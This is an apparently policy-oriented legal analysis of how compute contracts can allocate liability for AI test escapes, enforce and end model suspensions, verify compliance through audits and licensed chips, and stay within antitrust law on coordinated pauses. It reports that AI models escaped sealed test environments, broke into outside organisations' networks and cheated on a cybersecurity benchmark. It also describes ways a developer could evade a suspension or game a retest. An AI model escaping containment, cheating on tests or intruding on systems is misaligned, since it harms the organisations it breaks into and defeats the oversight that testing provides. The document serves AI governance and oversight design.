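To find out whether a model can hack a company, testers may remove its safeguards and give it tools and a realistic target. In 2026, models in some of these tests got into real companies' systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models also reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and entered outside organisations' systems.

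OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two of its independent testing partners had also identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. A safety condition that required a cyber test every six months would mean more of these tests, so the contract should settle who pays if one goes wrong.

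A victim that never agreed to the test can sue whichever party it thinks is responsible, and the contract can only divide the cost afterwards. Governments can sue too. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a ruling could change how companies divide the risk.

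The developer should generally pay first. It built the model, knows most about what it can do and earns money from it. It is also more likely than the tester to be able to pay. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit, but one serious breach could cost more. If testers had to bear losses on that scale, they might refuse to run the hardest tests or choose targets so artificial that the results meant little.

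However, a tester that never had to pay might become careless about containment. The contract could set out precautions, such as blocking the test machines from the internet and having a person watch the run. If the tester ignored them, it would pay up to the limit of its insurance. If it followed them and the model still got out, the developer would pay.

The provider should usually pay nothing for requesting a test that the contract allows. But it should share the loss if it insisted on a riskier test than the tester recommended, or if the test ran on the provider's machines and the provider failed to disconnect them when asked.

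A model's escape from a test is also evidence of how dangerous the model is. The tester should stop the run, warn the affected organisation and both parties, and then check whether the version customers use could escape too. Automatic suspension after every escape would give the developer a strong reason to push for easy tests.

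## How can a safety condition be enforced, and how does a suspension end?

A provider can enforce a safety condition by switching off machines, and a developer can enforce one by withholding fees. Either can act within hours, long before a court could hear the case, so much of the contract limits what each company may do alone. The contract also needs a fixed way to end a suspension, because a party that profits from the suspension would otherwise have reason to prolong it.

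### One trigger, from notice to resumption

The amounts and deadlines in this example are invented. Suppose a developer pays 100 a month for capacity, and one of its models uses 60% of that capacity, a share that costs 2 a day. The contract contains the two-part hacking trigger described earlier, which covers the model's skill and the strength of its safeguards. A hospital reports that AI agents have broken into its network, and the provider traces the traffic to the machines that run this model. From then on, the developer's fees for the suspended machines go into escrow, an account that neither company controls.

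| Day | Step | Who bears the cost | Penalty for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provider sends its evidence to the developer and an expert panel | Provider | If it had no reasonable grounds, it forgoes the fees and pays 15 |
| 0–5 | Provider suspends the model | Developer loses sales; fees go into escrow | Provider pays 5 a day if it continues past day 5 without permission |
| 5 | Panel decides whether the evidence justifies a longer stop | Both, equally | If the developer withholds records, the panel may assume they support the notice |
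| 5–20 | Tester runs the agreed test; panel decides whether the trigger has occurred | Losing party | If the developer obstructs the tester, the trigger counts as met |
| 20–80 | Developer repairs the model, which stays off | Developer pays fees up to day 30, then they stop | If the developer runs the model elsewhere, the provider may suspend all capacity at full fees |
| By day 80 | Tester retests the model, at most twice | Developer | Training on leaked test tasks counts as a failure |
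| After a pass | Provider restores the capacity within a day | Provider | Provider pays 5 for each day of delay |
| 80, without a pass | Either party may end this part of the contract | Developer pays up to 180, less what the provider earns by re-letting | A party that corrupted the test loses this right |

If the repaired model passes on day 50, the fees for the idle machines will total 100. The developer pays 60 and the provider forgoes the other 40.

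The short emergency stop follows a proposal in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) to give independent supervisors inside AI companies an emergency stop that only an outside body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. The proposal leaves the length of the stop open. Five days gives the panel time to read the evidence but not to run a full test, so it decides twice. If the panel misses the first deadline, the stop should lapse unless the developer caused the delay.

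The panel's decisions are a form of expert determination, in which the parties agree to let a named independent person or panel settle a technical question. This is usually faster than a lawsuit, and courts generally set the decision aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an expert who answered the wrong question. Disputes about what the contract means would still go to a judge or an arbitrator.

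A provider should pay less for an honest mistake than for abusing its power to stop the model. Otherwise, it will wait for certainty while the break-ins continue. Suppose the companies split the escrowed fees after an honest mistake. A mistaken five-day stop then costs the provider 5, and an abusive one costs it 25. If the panel takes one in five abusive stops for an honest mistake, an abusive stop costs the provider 21 on average, which is more than it would gain by using the stop to extract better terms worth 10.

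A provider may also fail to act because it needs the rent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to use its power, and a compute contract could require the provider to explain to the panel why it ignored a serious report. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distrust any stop mechanism that nobody has used or tested. The parties could rehearse a suspension once a year by switching off one model's machines for an hour, which would cost less than 0.1 in fees.

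The model stays off while the developer repairs it on isolated machines, unlike in an ordinary cure period. The other 40% of the capacity keeps running unless the developer moves the suspended model there or the provider cannot separate the two. Suspending everything would be simpler to check but would also stop safe models and perhaps the repair work.

The developer can also start the same process. If it finds the danger first, it switches off the model and sends the panel its evidence. The fees stop after the waiting period only if the panel confirms the finding. If the contract also covers the provider's own models, the developer can give notice about those.

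### Protecting customers

A hospital that uses the suspended model to sort emergency patients is not a party to the compute contract, and its own contract with the developer may allow the developer to cut it off without notice. The compute contract can reserve some capacity to run an older model that has passed the test and to let customers export their data. The developer would have to promise its customers the same protection and help them test the older model before they need it.

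Some customers may be able to keep using the suspended model for a while, depending on the danger. If criminals have learned to get past its safeguards, the panel could let a few vetted hospitals continue for 30 days while the developer blocks everyone else. If the model itself breaks into networks during ordinary work, vetting customers would not remove the danger, so the provider should switch it off for everyone.

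On the first day, the developer should stop accepting new customers for the model and tell existing ones what has happened, which functions they will lose and when the panel will next decide. It should tell them even if it would prefer to wait until the panel has confirmed the danger, because a customer such as a hospital needs those twenty days to prepare.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they consume. Heim and colleagues studied cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and developers and rated the use of such records "highly feasible", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The records do not show which model is on the chips, what people ask it or whether its safeguards are on. Each company's records also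 cover only its own services, so SpaceX could not tell from its own records whether Anthropic had moved a suspended model to Google.

Software can sometimes infer what kind of work the machines are doing. In research that Ansari describes, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and memory traffic. Even at that accuracy, half of a classifier's alarms would be false if one job in twenty were a training run and it misclassified training runs and other jobs at the same rate. Such classifiers become less accurate when a customer splits its training between providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their jobs.

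In any case, a provider already knows without a classifier that Anthropic trains AI models. It needs to know whether a particular model has stopped. If the contract suspends all the capacity, the provider can check the electricity meter to see whether the machines are off. A partial suspension is much harder to check. Training BLOOM, an older open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or just 0.05% of the power available at Colossus 1. A developer could presumably keep a suspended model running there for a few favoured customers without visibly changing the power bill.

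Greater visibility would also create risks, because a provider that could read a developer's prompts and weights could steal them or lose them to a thief, and the provider may be the developer's competitor. Developers therefore have good reason to encrypt their work and keep the provider's staff out. The provider can still help with testing by counting chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to issue warnings as a customer approaches a set amount of compute, without looking at the customer's data or code. A contract could treat such a warning as a sign that a new test is due.

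### Reports, audits and licensed chips

The cheapest way to fill the gaps is to make the developer report. The contract could require it to disclose any serious incident within 24 hours and to state each month which models ran where. But a developer can leave out whatever it wants to hide. Governments have the same problem. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The American reporting rules also covered cloud companies and showed that providers could report large clusters, but the government revoked the rules in January 2025.

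An auditor working inside the developer can compare the developer's reports with its internal records, including the list of models running at other providers. This is the best check now available on a partial suspension. As with a test result, the provider needs only the auditor's conclusion. But audits cost more than reports, and they cover a limited period, so a developer could restart the model after the auditor leaves. Unannounced visits would make that riskier for the developer.

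Hardware could in theory enforce the condition directly. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each AI chip, which would work only with a current licence:

1. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance of operations.
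4. The allowance falls with each operation, and when it reaches zero, the circuit blocks an essential function, such as routing data across the chip.

Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip. Someone who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control. The chip stops when approval runs out, so nobody needs to send an "off" signal to a machine that may be disconnected from the internet.

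A contract could make each licence depend on a current safety test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for governments, where an authority approves or refuses more computation depending on risk and compliance with safety rules. Petrie suggests that using the signing keys should require several independent parties to cooperate. If signing required any two of the provider, the developer and the tester, the provider could not stop the chips alone, and the developer could not keep them running alone.

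On-chip metering, the category that includes Petrie's design, is not ready. Ansari rates it as plausible but lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Even the shorter total, five and a half years, would run well past 2029, when SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are due to end. The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed those counters for finding faults, and software can access them too easily for secure metering.

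A software version might be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates, which change a chip's built-in software, might add operating licences to current AI chips. Petrie, who has also proposed a firmware version, warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by exploiting a single weak point. This matters less between two companies than between hostile states, because a seal that reveals tampering, backed by a large contractual penalty, might be enough for the companies.

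Even a finished chip would give a provider little extra control over its tenant, because the provider can already cut the electricity. That would also be faster than waiting for a licence to expire, since Petrie suggests licences that last for days in case the network fails. Licensed chips would be more useful for controlling the provider itself. If a shared test required SpaceX to suspend Grok, SpaceX would control the switches in its own data centre. A licence that needed the tester's signature would give Anthropic some assurance that the machines had stopped.

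Counting a chip's operations does not show whether it is running a suspended model or a safe one. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. This processor could confirm how much compute a training run had used, or allow a model to run only with approved safeguards. They expect the system to take several years to develop, and acknowledge that it could not determine intent. For example, it could not detect whether someone using a model to find security flaws in a program plans to repair or exploit them.

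### What the courts can add

Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. They suit a developer whose provider cut off access without justification, since the developer can show what replacement capacity cost. Lost sales are harder to recover, because the developer must prove them, and commercial contracts often exclude them or cap total damages.

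Damages do much less to protect the public. If a developer hides a failed test and keeps a dangerous model running, the provider still receives its rent and may lose almost nothing. People harmed by the model generally cannot sue under a contract they are not party to, so they would have to bring a separate claim for their injuries.

The parties can instead agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. The 15 for an abusive stop could pass as an estimate of the developer's lost sales over five days. A huge payment to the provider for a hidden test result would be harder to justify, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The contract could more safely give the provider what it would need after such a breach, including the cost of an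 investigation and the right to leave.

A court can also order a party to act or to stop acting, and can punish it for disobeying. An order to switch off a model is fairly simple to state and check. Judges are more reluctant to order a company to keep providing a complicated service, because they might have to supervise it for months. A developer that has lost its capacity therefore cannot count on getting it back this way. Even an urgent order can take longer to obtain than a five-day emergency stop would last. In the defence dispute, the California court suspended the government's measures 23 days after the Department of War formalised its designation of Anthropic.

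Release from payment is the developer's quickest remedy, because it can withhold the money. But if it was wrong to withhold payment, it has broken the contract and may have given the provider grounds to terminate. Paying the money into escrow removes most of this risk. Withholding works less well for a customer that has paid in advance, as Meta has under its CoreWeave contract, so the provider would have to promise a refund or a credit.

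### Why public terms of use are weaker

Most AI companies rely on standard terms of use that forbid harmful uses and training a competing model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable in the United States. When they wrote, some companies had suspended accounts for violations, but no developer had gone to court to seek damages or an injunction to enforce its terms.

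Their argument begins with copyright. A copyright owner can sue people who copy a work outside the terms of its licence, but model weights probably have no copyright protection. An automated process sets them with little direct human authorship, and they are functional, like methods and procedures, which copyright does not cover. Most model outputs probably have no protection either. The software that runs the weights may well be protected, but users can usually replace it with another program.

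Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would have the same effect as a copyright, and courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. Some follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, and almost always enforce the contract. Others reject more of these claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley think training one model on another's outputs is closely similar, so they consider bans on competition especially weak. Terms against harmful uses are more likely to be enforced, because they protect the public and are less concerned with controlling copies.

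Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads weights from a site that has removed the licence may never have accepted any terms. If the developer finds someone who accepted the terms and broke them, it may still struggle to show how much money it lost.

A negotiated contract between large companies avoids several of these problems. Both sides have signed it, each knows whom to sue, and each probably has enough money to pay. A promise to pay also makes it less likely that copyright law will override a contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup refused to enforce X's terms against a company that copied public posts, but said the case did not concern "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". That remark supports enforcing negotiated contracts, but he did not rule that they are always valid.

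Safety conditions are easiest to enforce in compute contracts, because the provider owns the machines and its right to stop supplying them does not depend on who owns the weights. A model licence is easier to challenge. Even between OpenAI and SpaceX, a ban on distillation comes close to a restriction on copying, and it would not bind an outsider who obtained the outputs from someone else. Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical protections than on doubtful contract terms, which favours hosting a model over releasing its weights.

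### Making supervision a condition of business

A developer that has a contract with one provider can still look for a less demanding one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers all make independent supervision a condition of doing business with an AI company. The supervisor would work inside the company like an embedded evaluator, but could also stop listed actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, so that no company paid its own.

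A developer that dismissed its supervisor could then lose its compute, its insurance and its customers at about the same time, which would be much harder to withstand than a dispute with one provider. The supervisor could also check whether a model suspended in one data centre was running in another, which providers cannot see.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that this would be enough. They write that a contract binds only those who sign it, and "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. They want the contract to specify in advance what happens if a company does any of these, and they think durable oversight will eventually need legislation. Under their proposal, the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of AI companies had joined, so that the first to sign are not penalised.

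The proposal is untested for AI, and three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The independent body that would extend emergency stops does not exist, so two companies that wanted such a clause now would have to appoint their own panel and pay it so that it depended equally on both.

### When should a restriction end?

Treaties offer surprisingly little guidance on how to end a restriction once the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early. Finke writes about states that agree to limit training compute, not about companies, but his four criteria for relaxing a limit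 can be adapted to a suspended model:

- **Accuracy:** does meeting the condition show that the danger has fallen, even if someone is trying to game it?
- **Verifiability:** can everyone tell whether the condition has been met?
- **Sovereignty:** do the parties keep enough freedom to leave if their assessment changes?
- **Precedent:** has a similar condition worked before?

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Companies should probably rank verifiability second. They need less freedom to leave than states do, because a court can hold them to a contract. A vague condition would also lead to expensive arguments about fees. Accuracy should stay first, since a test that is easy to check but easy to game would let a dangerous model return.

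A retest against a fixed pass mark is a reasonable compromise between ending every suspension after a set time and requiring experts to agree that the model is safe. A set time of, say, 60 days would be the easiest rule to apply, but the developer could wait it out without repairing anything. Expert agreement would be more accurate if the experts judged well, but it could leave the developer waiting indefinitely. The retest should use new tasks and cover the fault that caused the suspension, and the tester should check that the repair has not weakened other safeguards. The provider should not be able to add requirements once the developer has started work.

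A retest is harder to arrange when nobody foresaw the danger. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A contract could similarly give the panel 30 days to design a test for the new danger. If the panel failed, either party could end that part of the contract, but the developer should not be able to run the untested model on another provider's machines.

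Finke also expects states to raise a compute limit in steps. A repaired model could likewise return at a tenth of its former capacity for two weeks, under close monitoring and with vetted customers, before the provider restored the rest. This would catch some faults that the retest missed, but the provider would lose sales for two more weeks.

If the repair fails and the parties separate, the developer needs time to replace the capacity for its other models. Finke suggests four months' notice for a state leaving an agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic provide for only ninety days' notice. With that notice, a developer that could not rent a replacement would be without the capacity for at least a month, even if it started building the day it received notice.

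## Can competing developers lawfully bind each other to stop?

Competing developers can each decide independently to stop work on a dangerous model, but promising each other to stop may break American antitrust law. A safety condition between a provider and its customer is much easier to defend. But some providers also build models, so one clause can be both a term of supply and an agreement between rivals.

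### Agreements and separate decisions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, warns that a court could treat one as a limit on output.

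Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that acts alone does not violate it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were unilateral. If OpenAI had agreed with Anthropic that both would pause, subscribers could have sued both companies. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their loss. If a six-month joint pause deprived ten million subscribers of improvements worth $2 a month to each of them, their loss would be $120 million and the companies could owe $360 million.

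Safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, and left exceptions to Congress. Felstead (2026), in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But under the 1978 ruling, a court might disregard harm to outsiders, the main public reason for a pause. Developers would then have to argue that the pause helped competition, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust.

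### When the supplier is also a rival

Courts generally judge restrictions between a supplier and its customer under the rule of reason. A condition in a compute contract also supports a real transaction, since a provider that could not stop dangerous use of its machines might refuse to rent them out. Guidelines that the federal agencies used from 2000 to 2024 applied the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary for a productive collaboration (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the longer paper behind the Lawfare article). A bare agreement to pause is not part of such a collaboration.

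SpaceX sells Grok in competition with Anthropic's Claude, whereas CoreWeave does not compete with the developers it supplies. The legal risk of a safety condition between SpaceX and Anthropic therefore depends largely on what it restricts. If the condition only lets SpaceX switch off its own machines, SpaceX is deciding what to supply. If Anthropic must also withdraw a model from Google's and Amazon's data centres, SpaceX has obtained a promise that a rival will stop selling. A shared duty that made SpaceX suspend Grok everywhere would create the same problem in reverse. These broader duties would do the most to contain a dangerous model, but they are also the hardest to defend in court.

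In October 2025, eleven consumers sued Microsoft, alleging that it used its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing to restrict capacity, which made ChatGPT more expensive and worse, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes innovation and healthy competition. If a safety suspension slowed Claude while Grok gained customers, SpaceX could expect a similar complaint.

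### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which one developer's failed test would make others pause too. As Felstead describes it, coordinated pausing has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training it. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and withholds related research.
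3. Other developers receive notice of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

The legal trouble begins at step 3, because a developer stops selling a product when somebody else's model has failed. Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme, which Felstead assesses in turn:

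| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High: a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells every developer when any model fails | Lower, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
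| Legal duty | A law or regulation | None for a pause that the law requires |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe but leaves each developer free to keep developing. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that hold developers to a pausing agreement also prove that the agreement exists.

The mutual auditor version tries to avoid this by having each developer sign only with the auditor. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. Courts have applied that rule to sports leagues, whose teams must agree on rules before they can play. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers can sell models without agreeing on when to pause.

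A court may still find an agreement between developers that sign only separate contracts. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which Atlantic City casino hotels allegedly fixed room rates through shared software. A federal appeals court revived the case in July, relying on claims that each hotel knew its competitors were also supplying private data and that the hotels largely followed the software's recommendations. The federal appeals court covering California rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Safety results differ from room rates, but developers that knowingly followed the same auditor's instructions could face a similar argument.

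OpenAI already has a looser commitment of this kind. In its charter, it promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But it could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent, and the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement to limit output.

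### Three cases

Suppose SpaceX, as Anthropic's compute provider, suspends a Claude model on its machines because an independent tester has found that the model fails the two-part hacking test. The suspension improves safety by stopping the dangerous use of that computing capacity. It also harms competition, because Anthropic's customers may move to Grok and SpaceX may learn about a rival's unreleased models from the test.

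SpaceX can reduce the harm and its legal risk by limiting the suspension to its own machines and ending it when the model passes a retest. The tester should send SpaceX only the result, and the staff who receive it should not work on Grok. SpaceX should apply the same test to its other tenants' comparable models. If it tolerated a more dangerous model from a company that didn't compete with Grok, its safety reason would look like a pretext.

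Forbidding SpaceX to sell Grok to Anthropic's stranded customers would remove a motive for abuse, but it would also leave those customers with fewer choices, and it would itself be an agreement between rivals not to compete. The penalty in the earlier example for moving a suspended model to another provider also needs care, because it gives SpaceX some control over what Anthropic sells elsewhere. Having the tester notify the other provider, which would then make its own decision, would be easier to defend.

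Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree that both will pause their strongest models if either model fails a safety condition. This could improve safety because similar models may share the dangerous capability, and because neither company would have to fear being overtaken by the other while it makes repairs. But customers could lose two products when only one has proved dangerous, and the companies could use a borderline failure as an excuse to avoid expensive competition.

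A legally safer design would have the companies share warnings without requiring each other to stop. If one company's model failed a test, the tester would notify the other company, which would have its own comparable model tested within ten days and pause it only if it failed too. The companies could set a time limit on any pause and keep prices, release dates and training plans out of their discussions. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the Department of Justice has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 by itself, even without an agreement to fix prices.

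This change removes much of the reassurance that made the joint pause attractive, because a company whose model fails may lose customers to a rival whose model passed. Some legal risk would also remain, since the rivals would still have agreed on when each must withdraw a product.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 could protect part of the arrangement. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and testing under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for participants that notify the agencies. But Felstead notes that the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. The shared tests would probably qualify but the pause might not, so the companies would be wise to use separate contracts for them.

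Suppose the largest cloud companies agree to refuse capacity to any developer on a shared blacklist. The safety reason is strong, because a developer cut off by one provider could otherwise rent machines from another. But a mistaken or malicious listing could put a developer out of business. Providers may also gain if that happens, since some have invested in the developer's rivals. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

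The Supreme Court considered a very similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The maker of a gas burner claimed that a trade association had denied the burner a safety seal after unfair tests, and that gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal. The Court held that these claims, if true, described a violation of Section 1. Later decisions have been less willing to condemn every joint refusal to deal, but the legal risk is greatest where the companies control something their target needs in order to compete, as large compute providers may.

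Providers could instead share the test results and decide separately whether to supply the developer. The tester would publish its method, test any developer on the same terms, let the developer respond before reporting a failure, and retest promptly after a repair. Some providers might then keep supplying a developer whose model is dangerous, which the blacklist was meant to prevent. If every provider must refuse, it would be safer for a government to keep the list under a law that gives developers a right of appeal.

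Even sharing security information can attract suspicion. An article in ProMarket argued that an alliance of large companies to protect vital software from AI-enabled attacks risked violating Section 1. Aicentral connects this criticism to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose members get exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security flaws. Excluding competitors from a valuable tool raises a more serious concern than only circulating warnings.

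### How European law differs

The European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission can pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. Developers would therefore gain little protection in Europe by replacing one joint contract with several separate ones.

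European law has a more explicit exception. Companies may restrict competition if this improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. In 1999, the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. It counted environmental benefits for society as well as lower electricity bills for buyers.

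In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. An AI pause would resemble the washing-machine agreement in its purpose, but it would also restrict technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did. The developers would need good evidence that a narrower measure would not work and would have to leave room for competition.

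### The 2026 calls for coordinated pacing

In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reports that they asked for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together if necessary, rather than for an immediate pause.

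Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Holland & Knight summarise in three steps. The first would place independent evaluators inside each company. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued. The third would extend coordination to non-democratic governments. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government support and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

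The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly supported a rival's essay proposing a slowdown the day it was published. Within a week, four subscribers had sued all four companies in California over an alleged agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to "collective restraint". Supporting a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding plan, and courts require more than similar behaviour to infer an agreement. Still, the public replies give the plaintiffs more evidence than silence would have.

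OpenAI distinguished discussing safety from agreeing to slow down. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. However, Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown.

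On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company can carry out these measures alone, so they pose little antitrust risk, but they do not commit the companies to stop together.

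The accord is voluntary, so it does not impose the kind of legal duty in Alaga and Schuett's fourth version. The president's signature also would not protect companies that used it to justify a joint pause. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their price-fixing.

### Guidance and legislation

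The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to create safe harbours, or areas exempt from enforcement, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The old guidelines had a safe harbour for research collaborations that faced at least three independent efforts able to compete with them. A frontier pause fits badly into this approach because a pause works best if every leading developer joins.

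In September, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering new guidance and that Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. That statement would be a useful model for reports of attacks and flaws, but it does not cover the speed of development. In mid-November, experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still recommended guidance.

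Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, reply that it would sue, or decline to state its intention. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent work. But two companies negotiating a long contract could request a review before signing. A favourable reply would reassure them, though private plaintiffs and the states could still sue.

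Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal was in the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, it would let one developer warn another about a failed test but would not protect a promise to stop.

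Other bills would create duties instead of exemptions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None of the bills that would impose mandatory safety rules had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

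Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to a legal duty to stop. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. A developer that obeyed such an order would not need a rival's promise, but a failed hacking test might not be enough for the department to obtain the order.

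### Should safety agreements have an exemption?

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public models, and Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may be why. He favours amending the 1993 research law to allow pauses linked to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. Only Congress can give companies firm protection from private lawsuits under federal antitrust law, which is the strongest reason for preferring a statute to guidance.

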